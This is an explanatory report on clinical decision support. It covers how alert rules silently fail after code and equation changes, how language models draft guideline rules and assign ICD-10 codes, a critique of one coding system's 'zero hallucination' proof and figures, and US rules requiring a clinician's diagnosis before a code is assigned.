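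| Antiplatelet drug for coronary disease | A drug classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

These are counts of alerts, and one patient can set off the same alert many times, so far fewer patients were affected.

Amiodarone is a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, and the rule triggered an alert for a thyroid test once a patient had taken it for a year. When the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued, and new patients would not have triggered an alert in their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. One of the researchers found the fault by accident while demonstrating the alert to outsiders on test patients, and the team fixed it the next day.

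That discovery led the team to graph all 201 active alerts, and the lead alert stood out because it had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. The rule had gained conditions on the child's gender and smoking status with no values to match, so the system always treated them as false. The staff's change log had no entry for this and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see what had happened. A search for unreachable rules would probably have found the problem as soon as someone ran it.

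Users reported both floods of extra alerts almost immediately, but nobody reported the missing alerts. This is worrying for rules that write diagnosis codes in the background, because they show no alert even when they work, so a doctor has little chance of noticing that one has stopped.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 11 saw four or more a year. Eighteen blamed changes to codes or data fields, and the same number blamed upgrades of the record system. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 sites, while ongoing testing had revealed them at only nine. No respondent was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey cannot show how common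 malfunctions were across American hospitals, or how common they are now.

Later work suggests the causes have changed little. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same causes across organisations and record systems, including updated code sets, upgrades and rules that broke when staff moved them between computing environments. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine cases, commonly caused by drug-route lists that included routes by which a drug does not reach the whole body. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) adds changes in clinical recommendations and hospital policy to these causes.

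### Counting how often each rule fires

A rule fires when its conditions hold and the program acts on it. Counting the firings each day is an easy way to notice a fault. The lead alert should have fired about 208 times a day, so a day with none would have been conspicuous. Faults are harder to notice in a rule for a rare disease. A working rule that fires once a week on average will not fire at all in 37% of weeks. The chance of three such weeks in a row is about 5%, so only then would the lack of firings suggest a fault.

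A slow decline in alerts can also escape notice. The amiodarone alert lost 29% of its expected firings over more than three years, so comparing each week with the week before would have shown almost nothing. Tracking the number of alerts per patient taking the drug would have worked better, as long as the program counted patients under both drug codes. It also helps to count the incoming results for each test, because a drop to zero usually means that the test's code has changed.

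Counting how often a rule fires cannot reveal an error that was there from the start. Rule 3 would fire for the same small group of patients every month, and its graph would look normal. A normal count also does not mean that a rule is useful. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, an October 2026 paper covering interviews at the same Boston hospital, one clinician said of the sepsis alert, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it". Groups of staff, including pharmacists and nurses, now govern the hospital's alerts.

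### A revision that left the threshold alone

When a guideline changes a threshold, maintainers can compare the old and new text and update the number in the rule. The 2021 revision of the eGFR equation was harder to spot because the threshold for kidney disease stayed at 60 while the calculation behind each result changed.

The older equations gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all American laboratories replace them with a new equation that doesn't include race. Until then, laboratories had been using different equations. *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations* (Miller, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 survey in which 43% of laboratories used an equation from 2006,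 34% used one from 2009, and 23% used one that was unsuitable for current creatinine measurements.

The comparison of the equations shows patients crossing the threshold of 60 in both directions. For an 80-year-old Black woman with a creatinine of 1.00 mg/dL, eGFR falls from 62 under the 2009 equation to 57 under the new one. For a 50-year-old woman who is not Black and has the same creatinine, it rises from 59 under the 2006 equation to 69 under the new one. Neither woman's kidneys have changed, but a rule with this threshold would now flag the first and stop flagging the second. If the second woman already has a kidney disease code, it stays in her record until someone reviews it.

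In British primary care data, *Potential impact of NICE guidelines on referrals from primary care to nephrology* found that moving from the 2006-type equation to the new one would reduce the number of people with stage 3 to 5 kidney disease by a factor of about 1.2, and that older women were the most likely to lose the diagnosis. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the US veterans' health system the total barely changed, but more Black veterans were classified as having stage 3 or 4 disease.

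When a laboratory changes its eGFR equation, a rule that looks for two low readings over time can treat the difference between equations as a change in the patient. The National Kidney Foundation therefore tells laboratories not to graph old and new results together. Labcorp (2022), a large American laboratory company, told customers that patients did not need retesting, since the creatinine test had not changed. This means a rule base can store each creatinine result and recalculate every eGFR with one equation.

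The change also brought a new test code. LOINC (2022), the standard catalogue of codes that laboratories use to label results, advises creating a separate result field when a calculation changes, so that old and new results can be told apart. At Labcorp, one new code replaced two old ones, and practices that received results electronically had to update their systems. If a practice did not, a rule that looked for the old codes would receive no new results. The amiodarone alert failed this way.

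A federal quality measure that checks whether patients with diabetes have had their kidneys tested had a similar problem. In *CMS 951v1 LOINC code value set for Laboratory Test, Performed*, an entry on the government's issue tracker, Saint Luke's Health System complained that the measure did not count completed tests under the new code. The measure's maintainers replied that they could not change the current version and that the code would count from January 2024, more than two years after the recommendation. They suggested using an older code until then. Another user made the same complaint in *CMS 951-Kidney Health Evaluation* and got the same answer. A laboratory that followed this advice could file new results under an old code, the mixture that a separate field is supposed to prevent.

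Laboratories switched to the 2021 race-free kidney function equations at very different speeds. The veterans' system ordered all its laboratories to change by 1 April 2022. In a national survey that March, about 75% of laboratories knew of the new equations and about 30% had adopted them (Bonislawski, 2022, *CAP Survey Sees Labs Aware of New Kidney Function Equations*). By 2023, adoption of the creatinine equation was 65.8% (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024, *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*). The laboratory network NorDx scheduled its change for June 2025 (*Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Changes*), and in April 2026 the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan (2026) was still offering laboratories a template letter to announce theirs. Many European laboratories use the 2009 equation without its race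 term, and *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation* describes the 2021 equation as less accurate for people who are not Black. A company that sells one rule base in several places therefore has to know which equation each laboratory uses.

It is unclear who should notice these changes. The laboratory guidance by Miller and colleagues lists the people to inform, including doctors, pharmacists, dietitians, researchers and patients, but not the people who maintain rule bases. A software company can protect itself by storing with each rule the guideline edition, test codes and equation it depends on, and the name of the person responsible. When a code or equation changes, the company can then search for every rule that uses it. Wright and colleagues recommended such tools in 2016, along with retesting all the rules after any change and having someone other than a rule's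 writer test it.

### Rules drafted by language models

Turning a guideline into rules by hand is slow, and since 2025 researchers have been testing whether language models can do it. The clearest measurements come from *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.5 on British guidelines for diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer. The model first listed the diseases, symptoms and tests in the text, then the relations between them, and then wrote 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. When the model was given no worked examples, its output was not a valid program.

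Three clinicians independently reviewed every rule against the original sentence. They judged most of the rules correct, and their agreement was fairly good (a kappa of about 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also consistently mishandled sequences. For example, when given an instruction to offer a particular scan before draining the bile duct, it did not represent the drainage as a separate step. The model rarely invented content. It did so once in the pancreatic rules, when it replaced a general CT scan with a specialised one that nearby sentences mentioned often.

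The researchers then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient cases. On average, 89% of the program's recommendations matched the clinicians' reference answers, and it produced 77% of the recommendations it should have. Most of the errors arose when the language model turned the patient's description into facts for the rules, rather than in the rules themselves. The 20 cases used only about 64% of the rules, so the rest were not tested. The program treats any fact missing from the record as false, so a patient who never had a test can look the same as one with a normal result. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for clinics and that expert review is still necessary.

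Newer models have drafted larger sets of rules, but the errors in those drafts have been measured less. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write the code for three sets of guideline rules, then revised it after structural checks, example tests and their own review. They do not report how many errors the drafts contained, and they state that these checks are not independent clinical validation. Their experiments show how much the rules depend on their inputs. When a small language model supplied structured facts about lung cancer patients, the rules chose the same treatment category as the clinicians in 67.0% of cases, but in only 24.7% when it instead supplied a free-text summary and its own estimate of the cancer's stage.

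Their lung cancer rules also end with a catch-all that labels any patient without distant spread who fits no earlier rule "resectable", meaning that surgery is an option. A search for gaps would find none, because every patient gets an answer. But a patient could also get this label because the model failed to extract their lymph node result, so the patients who reach the catch-all need a separate review.

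Some developers have automated part of the checking. In *MedGuideX* (2026), one language model converts each recommendation into a decision tree, and another checks that the conditions are clear, that every branch ends in an output and that the guideline supports every variable. The researchers then compile the tree into a program and test that it runs and agrees with the tree. These steps would find a gap, but if the tree has the wrong unit, the program will have the same error and still pass the test. The format of the guideline also matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* (Yan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two leading models write database queries from clinical definitions. Both captured the main logic from structured text but did much worse when they had only a diagram, which is how many guidelines present their decisions.

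Laboratory thresholds are simpler than cancer pathways, so a model would probably draft them more accurately. The remaining errors would be small, such as the wrong unit in rule 3. After reading forty rules, a clinician could easily miss the difference between the guideline's "30 mg/g" and the draft's "30 mg/mmol", but a test patient with a ratio of 30 mg/g would always reveal it.

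## What does a rule check guarantee about a learned coder?

Some learned programs start from the doctor's written note instead of laboratory values and turn it into diagnosis codes. A developer can check each proposed code against a set of rules before accepting it. One such system comes with a proof that it never "hallucinates", meaning that it never produces plausible output with no basis. How useful the proof is depends on which mistakes it rules out and how common the others are.

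### How well programs code notes in 2026

Researchers usually score a coding program against the codes that the hospital's own coders recorded. Precision is the positive predictive value of the program's codes, meaning the share that match the record, and recall is the share of the recorded codes that it found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the hospital recorded ten codes and the program writes eight, six of which match, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.67.

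Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) describes a test in which researchers gave language models the descriptions of more than 27,000 codes from a year of routine care and asked for the codes. All four models were right less than half the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Large language models are poor medical coders*. That test mostly measured whether a model had memorised the codebook, and later systems let the model look codes up. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes a test on 500 emergency visits in which the model first put the diagnosis into words and then chose from ten similar descriptions in past records. All nine models improved, and in many cases reviewers preferred their codes to the physicians'. This second test covered only the main diagnosis of patients who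 went home.

Coding a whole hospital stay is much harder, because the program must find every reportable condition and choose among more than 70,000 codes. Most researchers test this on MIMIC, a public collection of records from one Boston hospital. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* (Chen, Hsu and Chen, 2026) compares programs trained on MIMIC notes, and *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) presents a newer trained model. *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 without training it on the notes, with a second copy of the model as reviewer. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives several language models tools for searching the official code lists. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training BioMistral, a small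 medical language model, on one Taiwanese hospital's records and testing it there and at a second hospital.

| Study | Program | Test notes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | PLM-ICD, a trained classifier | 19,827 Boston stays | 0.59 |
| *Beyond ICD Codes* | Trained language model | Boston stays | 0.60 |
| Ghaffari and colleagues | GPT-5 with a reviewer | 500 Boston stays | 0.41 |
| Yock and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools | 150 Boston stays | 0.35 for rare codes, 0.58 for common ones |
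| Dai and colleagues | Trained BioMistral | The hospital it was trained on | 0.80 |
| Dai and colleagues | The same model | A second hospital | 0.64 |

The studies chose notes and averaged scores in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. Trained programs do best on codes that appear often in their training data. In the test by Yock and colleagues, PLM-ICD scored 0.66 on common codes and 0.23 on rare ones. A program trained at one hospital may also do worse at another. One of the older models that Dai and colleagues tested had a precision of 88% at its own hospital and 14% at the second. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 have successors, which may do better.

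Narrower tasks are easier. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, the better model reached an F1 of 0.87, but it only had to find symptoms and give the first three characters of each code. *Large language models as medical code selectors* reports that 28 of 33 models scored above 0.8 when matching a short phrase to a primary care code from a list of candidates.

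The hospital's codes are imperfect, so a mismatch is not always the program's mistake. Chen and colleagues cite agreement between professional coders of only 60 to 80% on complex cases. Ghaffari and colleagues had a model classify 1,028 mismatches, and it attributed 25% to gaps in the documentation, mostly cases where the discharge summary did not seem to support the recorded code. Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo, in *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, compared a commercial coding program with human coders on 18,515 stays at a Belgian hospital. Twenty-five coders reviewed 2,563 stays that the program had coded as more severe and found that many of the extra diagnoses were real. The researchers still judged the program unreliable on its own and the human coding incomplete.

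### Five checks on each proposed code

*Hybrid-Code v2*, by Yu of the health software company Zyter|TruCare, describes a system that tries to keep a learned coder safe with rules. The system collects candidate codes by looking up a note's medical terms in a knowledge base that pairs terms with about 1,500 codes, and by asking BioMistral, this time without any training on coding, to list codes that the note supports. Each candidate then has to pass five checks.

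| Check | Accepts a code if | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The code is in the official codebook | Exact lookup |
| Evidence | Some text in the note supports it | Similarity score between pieces of text |
| Negation | The note does not deny the condition | Phrases such as "ruled out" |
| Temporal | The condition is current | Phrases such as "history of" |
| Exclusion | It does not conflict with another code | Exact lookup in a list of forbidden pairs |

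Yu distinguishes Type I hallucinations, which are codes that do not exist, from Type II hallucinations, which are real codes for diseases the patient does not have. The paper's guarantee of "zero Type I hallucination" has a short proof. Let C be the set of all codes in the codebook, and let A be the set of codes the system assigns to a note.

1. Take any code k in A.
2. The system assigns a code only if it passes all five checks, so k passed the format check.
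3. The format check accepts k only if k is in C.
4. Therefore k is in C. Since k could be any code in A, every code in A is in C.

The proof is correct, but it uses only the format check. The conclusion would still follow if the other four checks accepted everything, or if a program ignored the note and picked codes from the codebook at random. If the system gave the 68-year-old woman I50.9, the code for heart failure, when her heart was healthy, the guarantee would still hold because I50.9 exists. Yu acknowledges this in a remark after the proof and measures Type II errors separately, through precision.

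Even a check that a code exists depends on the codebook the developer has loaded. A lookup in last year's edition accepts codes that the new one has removed, and a lookup that includes headings accepts E78, which is not billable on its own.

Yu states a second guarantee, that every assigned code has supporting text in the note. The proof is that every assigned code passed the evidence check. The guarantee is true by definition, because "supporting text" here means any text the check accepts, including text it has misread.

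### Real codes that are still wrong

Two of the 2026 studies show that checking whether a code exists does little to establish whether it is right. Ghaffari and colleagues found that 99.86% of the ICD-10 codes GPT-5 produced were in their reference table, but only about 38% matched the hospital's record in their 500-note test. Out of every 1,000 codes, about one was missing from the table and about 620 were in it but did not match the record. The researchers state that a code's presence in the table does not make it clinically correct.

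Yock and colleagues built a stricter check, which rejected any code the model had not already found by searching the official lists. The model could read a code's full official entry, including its coding rules, before submitting the code. Even so, only 36 to 56% of the submitted codes were correct, depending on the model, and the models had read the official entry for 74 to 95% of the wrong ones. The difficulty was deciding which of many real codes applied to the patient.

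The official lists were still useful to search. Opus 4.6 scored 0.35 on rare codes when it could search them, compared with 0.18 from memory. A filter at the end cannot give that benefit, because it can only remove codes. Suppose the right code is E11.9 but a model writes E11.99, which does not exist. The format check deletes it, and unless the knowledge base supplies E11.9, the woman's diabetes is missing from the list. Without the check, an insurer would normally have rejected E11.99 and someone would have corrected it, but nobody may notice a missing code.

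Yock and colleagues describe a case in which the doctors could not decide between colitis and appendicitis. Opus 4.6 coded both, because the coding rules for hospital inpatients treat uncertain diagnoses as if they were confirmed, and both codes matched the record. It also coded sleep apnoea from the patient's medical history. That counted as an error because the hospital's coders had left it out, although the patient may well have it. Whether a code is counted as correct therefore does not establish whether the patient has the disease.

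### What the other four checks can miss

Only the evidence, negation and temporal checks could catch a real code for the wrong disease, and Yu describes all three as heuristic. The temporal check treats "history of" as a sign that a condition is past. Doctors also use the phrase for lifelong diseases, so the check could remove E11.9 from a note that begins "68-year-old woman with a history of type 2 diabetes". In one of the paper's examples, a patient with a "history of asthma" has a flare-up and should get the asthma code. In another, a patient with a "history of atrial fibrillation" should get no code. The check needs information from the rest of the note to tell these cases apart.

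The negation check has a similar problem because its list of phrases includes "no" and "not". "No evidence of pulmonary embolism" should block a code, but "no improvement in her diabetes" should not. A sentence such as "her mother has type 2 diabetes" could pass all five checks, since the code exists, the text mentions the disease, and no phrase marks it as negated or past.

The evidence check accepts clinical findings "consistent with the code description", but a single high glucose reading is consistent with diabetes and does not establish it. Finding the right evidence is also harder than finding the right code. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), a model trained and tested on synthetic notes had an F1 of 0.70 for the exact code, and 0.63 when it also had to locate the supporting text.

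All these checks compare a code with the note. If the woman had eaten before her blood test and the doctor wrote "type 2 diabetes" anyway, E11.9 would be the right code for the note, and no check on the text could find the mistake.

### An exclusion rule that would reject diabetes

ICD-10-CM lists pairs of codes that should not appear together, such as type 1 diabetes (E10) and type 2 diabetes (E11). The fifth check is supposed to enforce this, and Yu writes it as a formula:

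accept k if there is no code k′ in K such that (k, k′) is a forbidden pair

K is the knowledge base, so the formula compares each code with every code in K, not with the patient's other codes. A knowledge base of common diagnoses very probably contains both E10 (type 1 diabetes) and E11 (type 2 diabetes). If it does, the formula rejects both codes for every patient, because it rejects each one when the other is in K.

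The program probably does not work this way, because the paper's results change little when the check is switched off. The check was probably meant to compare k with the other codes for the same note. That version also needs a rule for deciding which code to keep if the woman's candidates include both E10.9 and E11.9. Rejecting both would remove her diabetes from the list, and keeping whichever came first could leave her coded as type 1.

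### Which of the reported results hold

Yu tested the system on 5,000 MIMIC notes. Its precision is 92% in the abstract but 88% in the introduction, the main results and the conclusion. The results table has 92% in the row for GPT-4, so the abstract's figure may come from the wrong row, and 88% is the one to use.

The headline coverage of 85% is the share of notes with at least one correct code. A note with ten diagnoses counts as covered if the system finds one of them. Yu advises readers to give recall and F1 more weight. Yu also stresses a gain of 40 percentage points in coverage over a rule-based system, but that system had only 38 rules because Yu deliberately kept the rule set minimal.

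The reference answers are another weakness. These notes carry codes from ICD-9, the older classification, so Yu converted them to ICD-10 with the government's mapping tables, in which only 24.3% of the mappings are exact. For example, ICD-9 mostly does not record whether an injury is on the left or the right, but ICD-10-CM often does. A system that correctly read "left wrist" could be marked wrong because the converted answer did not specify a side.

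To test the effect of this, Yu reports separate results for 1,215 notes whose codes all have exact mappings, and precision there is 93%. But the number 1,215 looks as if it was calculated from the table of mappings and not counted from the notes. It is exactly 24.3% of the 5,000 test notes, and 24.3% is the share of mappings in the table that are exact. Every test note has at least five codes, so if each code had a 24.3% chance of an exact mapping, only about four notes would qualify. Common codes may map exactly more often, but each code would need a chance of about 75% to produce 1,215 notes.

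Other figures contradict the proof or each other. Yu switched off parts of the system in turn:

| Version | Precision | Recall | Codes that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88% | 82% | 0% |
| Without negation check | 82% | 79% | 8% |
| Without temporal check | 85% | 80% | 2% |
| Without exclusion check | 86% | 83% | 3% |
| Without any checks | 85% | 63% | 15% |

The format check alone keeps out nonexistent codes, according to the proof, so the middle three versions should also show 0%. Either they ran without the format check or the last column counts something else. Recall also fell from 82% to 63% when all the checks were removed. This is odd because a check can only reject codes, so removing checks should leave recall the same or higher.

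The comparison with GPT-4 includes an impossible result. At one setting, reportedly, 90% of its codes were correct and 18% did not exist. A nonexistent code cannot be correct, so the two figures cannot total more than 100%. At least one of them is wrong or was not measured as defined.

The scores are also far higher than other researchers have measured. Yu reports an F1 of 0.86 for Hybrid-Code and 0.78 for ClinicalBERT, an older model that reads at most a few hundred words of a note. Chen and colleagues tested the same kind of model on only the 50 most common codes and measured 0.46. They also tested BioMistral on 200 stays without training it, which is how Hybrid-Code uses it, and measured 0.006. Hybrid-Code also uses a knowledge base, and the two tests used different notes, so the numbers need not match. But a gap this large suggests that Yu's test was much easier or that its figures are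 unreliable.

According to the limitations section, the knowledge base grew from the same collection of records that the test notes came from, which may inflate coverage. A manual audit of 200 new entries found 164 fully correct, 22 in the right category but not specific enough, and 14 wrong. The format check would accept a wrong entry that pairs a term with a real code for another disease, as in CureMD's table, where E55 and E78 are swapped.

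### What 88% precision means for one patient

Even if the 88% is right, it describes single codes, and a patient's record contains a whole list. If a note gets ten codes and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.88 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 28%. About 72% of notes would then contain at least one wrong code. The same calculation for other levels of precision gives:

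| Precision | Notes with a wrong code, 5 codes each | 10 codes each | 20 codes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% (Opus 4.6 with search tools) | 94% | 99.7% | Nearly all |
| 88% (Hybrid-Code) | 47% | 72% | 92% |
| 92% (Hybrid-Code's abstract) | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Errors are probably not independent, since a confusing note can produce several at once. They would then be concentrated in fewer notes, but the average would still be 1.2 wrong codes per note. For 100 such notes, the system would assign 1,000 real codes, of which 880 would be right and 120 would be for the wrong condition. At a recall of 82%, it would also miss about 190 codes that should have been assigned.

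Getting the complete list of codes exactly right is even harder. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) tests language models on producing the exact set of codes for each of 1,000 Boston discharge summaries and reports low exact-match results.

Yu suggests using Hybrid-Code to fill in codes for a human coder to review, and notes that nobody has yet compared it with certified coders. The reviewer would receive a list in which about one code in eight is wrong. Every code would already have passed all five checks, so the reviewer would have to go back to the note to find the wrong ones.

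## May a laboratory result become a diagnosis code without a clinician?

On a claim to an American insurer, a laboratory result may not become a diagnosis code without a clinician. Under the official coding guidelines, a program like Hybrid-Code may translate a doctor's written diagnosis into a code, but a rule base like CureMD's may not assign one from blood results alone, however accurate the rule is.

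### What the guidelines require

HIPAA, the federal law on health data and billing, requires anyone who assigns ICD-10-CM codes to follow the coding guidelines. In the edition for fiscal year 2027, CMS and NCHS base each code on "the provider's diagnostic statement that the condition exists". A provider is a physician or other qualified practitioner who is legally accountable for establishing the patient's diagnosis, so neither a program nor a coder qualifies.

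The same provision, Section I.A.19, adds that code assignment "is not based on clinical criteria", which are all that a rule base contains. The woman's doctor may diagnose diabetes from her two abnormal results, but a program may not report E11.9 from them. The word "confirmed" also has a different meaning in coding. Coders may report HIV, Zika and COVID-19 only when a provider has confirmed them, and the provider's statement is enough even if the record contains no positive test.

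Section I.B.14 has ten exceptions for which a coder may rely on documentation by a nurse, a dietitian or another clinician. They are body mass index, the depth of certain ulcers, the stage of pressure ulcers, coma scores, stroke scores, social circumstances, the affected side of the body, blood alcohol level, missing vaccinations and the intent behind a firearm injury. Blood alcohol level is the only laboratory measurement among them, and a clinician must still document it.

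Even in these cases, the guidelines require the associated diagnosis to come from the provider. A coder can report a body mass index of 32 from a dietitian's note but cannot add obesity until the provider documents it. This applies even though doctors define obesity in adults as a body mass index of 30 or more, which is as simple to apply as any laboratory rule.

Under Section III.B, coders do not report a hospital patient's abnormal findings "unless the provider indicates their clinical significance". If a result is abnormal and the provider has ordered more tests or started treatment, the coder may ask the provider whether to add it. Section IV.H applies to office visits and other outpatient care, where coders may not code a diagnosis that the provider calls "probable", "suspected" or "consistent with" a disease. They report what the visit established, such as a symptom or an abnormal test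 result. Hospitals, however, code a disease that is still "probable" at discharge as if it were established, so a program used in both settings needs data on where the patient was treated.

Outpatient tests that a physician has interpreted come closest to an exception. If a pathologist's final report on a biopsy gives a definite diagnosis, the coder may code that diagnosis. This provision does not cover a glucose reading from an analyser, because no physician has interpreted it.

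### The COVID-19 exception and its end

For five years, a documented positive test was enough by itself to assign U07.1, the COVID-19 code. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Coding and Reporting Guidelines* (2020) set this rule, effective that April, and also required coders to treat a presumptive positive as confirmed. The American Hospital Association's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding ICD-10-CM Coding for COVID-19* defines a presumptive positive as a positive result at local or state level.

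Until 1 April 2025, a person without symptoms who tested positive for COVID-19 counted as infected. The coder now has to ask the provider whether the person has COVID-19, because a false positive is possible and the provider is responsible for confirming the diagnosis (RACmonitor, *Important News*, 2025).

The concern is reasonable for people without symptoms, because few of them are infected. If 1% of them have the virus and a test has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, just over half of the positive results are false.

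### Where the software has to stop

For the 68-year-old woman, the guidelines work out as follows.

| What has happened | Diagnosis codes the claim may contain |
|---|---|
| At the check-up, the doctor notes a fasting glucose of 133 | Examination with abnormal findings (Z00.01) and a code for raised blood glucose (R73) |
| The doctor adds "probable type 2 diabetes" and orders an HbA1c | The same two codes |
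| The HbA1c comes back at 6.8% and the rule base confirms diabetes | No diabetes code yet |
| The doctor reads the result at the next visit and writes "type 2 diabetes" | E11.9 |

When the HbA1c result arrives, software can flag it, show it beside the threshold, suggest a follow-up visit and draft a question for the doctor. It must not assign a diagnosis code until the doctor states the diagnosis. A program can then convert her statement into the code E11.9, because the guidelines specify whose statement the code must be based on but do not require a person to look up the code.

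The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Publication of OIG Compliance Program Guidance for Clinical Laboratories* (1998) makes the same distinction. It advises laboratories not to use programs that insert diagnosis codes automatically without diagnostic information from whoever ordered the test. Laboratories may translate a doctor's written diagnosis into a code, and they should contact the doctor if the diagnosis is missing. Medicare's contractors could limit coverage of a test to certain diagnoses, so a laboratory that supplied the diagnosis itself could make its own test payable. The guidance is voluntary and addresses laboratories, but a practice that sells both care and tests has a similar incentive.

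A doctor's advance approval of a rule does not seem to be enough to assign a diagnosis code, even if a practice argues that every code then reflects its doctors' judgement. Section I.A.19 requires a statement that the patient has the disease, and a doctor who approved a rule last year has made no such statement about this woman. This is an inference, because the guidelines do not mention rule bases. The COVID-19 provision supports it, because it requires a question to the provider even after a positive result on a test for one specific disease. Doctors can authorise tests in advance, and the Inspector General's guidance accepts follow-up tests that run automatically after an abnormal result, provided the order form states the condition that triggers them.

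It would be medically sensible for software to record diabetes and leave the type to a clinician, but ICD-10-CM has no code for diabetes of unstated type. When a record doesn't give the type, coders use the default code, E11, which means type 2. A program that left the type open would therefore still put type 2 on the claim.

Ordering medically unnecessary tests just to reach a more specific code is also inappropriate, according to CMS and NCHS. An antibody test for type 1 diabetes is justified if the result could change the woman's treatment.

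### The problem list and the claim

A code can also go on the problem list, the part of the record that collects a patient's relevant past and current diagnoses. Each organisation sets its own policy for this list, according to *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), a standard from ACDIS and AHIMA, two American associations for coders and the staff who review clinical records. The coding guidelines govern what a practice reports, so a practice could let software add entries to the list without breaking them.

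The danger is that the entry is later copied to a claim. Suppose a rule that requires only one result adds N18 (chronic kidney disease) to the woman's problem list in March after an eGFR of 58, and in June she sees the doctor about a sore knee. A billing program that copies the list would report kidney disease for a visit at which nobody considered her kidneys. Section IV.J limits outpatient codes to documented conditions that exist at the time of the visit and "require or affect patient care, treatment or management".

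One unverified entry can also change another code. Where the ICD-10-CM index links two conditions by the word "with", coders presume that one caused the other unless the record clearly states that they are unrelated. The index links diabetes and chronic kidney disease (N18) in this way. If a doctor had documented type 2 diabetes and N18 were added from the problem list, the claim would have E11.22, type 2 diabetes with diabetic chronic kidney disease, although no doctor had diagnosed kidney disease or attributed it to diabetes.

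Software could more safely add the result itself, such as "eGFR 58 on 4 March, not yet reviewed", to a field that the billing program does not read. Software can also help clear old entries. ACDIS and AHIMA give the example of a list that still includes acute kidney injury after the patient's creatinine has returned to its usual level. In that case, staff ask the clinician whether the injury has resolved.

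### A correct code for a disease the patient does not have

Under Section I.A.19, a provider's statement that the patient has a condition is sufficient to assign the code. A code can therefore follow the coding rules and still lack clinical validity, meaning that the patient does not meet accepted medical criteria for the condition.

| | The doctor has written "type 2 diabetes" | The doctor has not |
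|---|---|---|
| Results meet the criteria | The code is correct and clinically valid | No code, but a reason to ask the doctor |
| Results do not meet the criteria | The code is correct but open to challenge | No code |

Insurers and auditors therefore review clinical validity separately, for anaemia codes among others. ICD10monitor's *When the Coding Guidelines Meet the Two Controlling Systems* describes how the two tests can conflict in hospitals. If a doctor writes "probable pneumonia" at discharge, the coder must report pneumonia. An auditor may then look for evidence that the record does not contain, and an insurer may refuse to cover a service that its policy reserves for confirmed disease. The article's author, who directs the documentation team at a university hospital, argues that each party is right under its own rules. The patient's record is still less accurate, because it now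 lists a definite diagnosis where the doctor gave a probable one.

A rule base could be more useful for checking diagnosis codes than for assigning them. The diabetes rule could find records that include E11 but no result in the diabetes range, and a coder could then ask the doctor for the evidence. Some of these patients will have diabetes that is controlled by treatment, so a current HbA1c of 6.1% does not refute the diagnosis. The program would have to check older results and prescriptions before flagging a record.

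### How a coder may question a doctor

This kind of question is called a provider query. Coders and documentation staff send one when the record is unclear or contradictory, when results point to a diagnosis nobody has written down, or when a written diagnosis seems to lack support. Whoever answers must have cared for the patient during that visit or stay, so a medical director cannot answer for a colleague. The clinician's signed answer is enough for a code if it is part of the permanent record.

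Wording matters because the person asking often works for an organisation that gains from one of the answers. ACDIS and AHIMA therefore forbid leading queries. A query may not mention payment or quality scores, and it has to present evidence from the record, with its source, without interpreting it. If a patient's haemoglobin is 10 grams per decilitre, for example, the query gives the number and does not call it anaemia. Here are four possible prompts for the woman's doctor:

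| Prompt | Does it meet the standard? |
|---|---|
| "Add E11.9? Yes / No" | No. A yes/no question may not introduce a diagnosis that is not already documented. |
| "Type 2 diabetes query", followed by her results | No. The title names the diagnosis. |
| "Document diabetes to complete this patient's risk score" | No. It refers to payment and points to one answer. |
| "Blood glucose query. Fasting glucose 133 mg/dL and HbA1c 6.8% (laboratory reports, with dates). Please clarify any related diagnosis: type 2 diabetes; another type of diabetes (specify); another explanation (specify); unable to determine." | Yes. |

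The last prompt could also include the American Diabetes Association's thresholds at the end, with the source and no highlighting.

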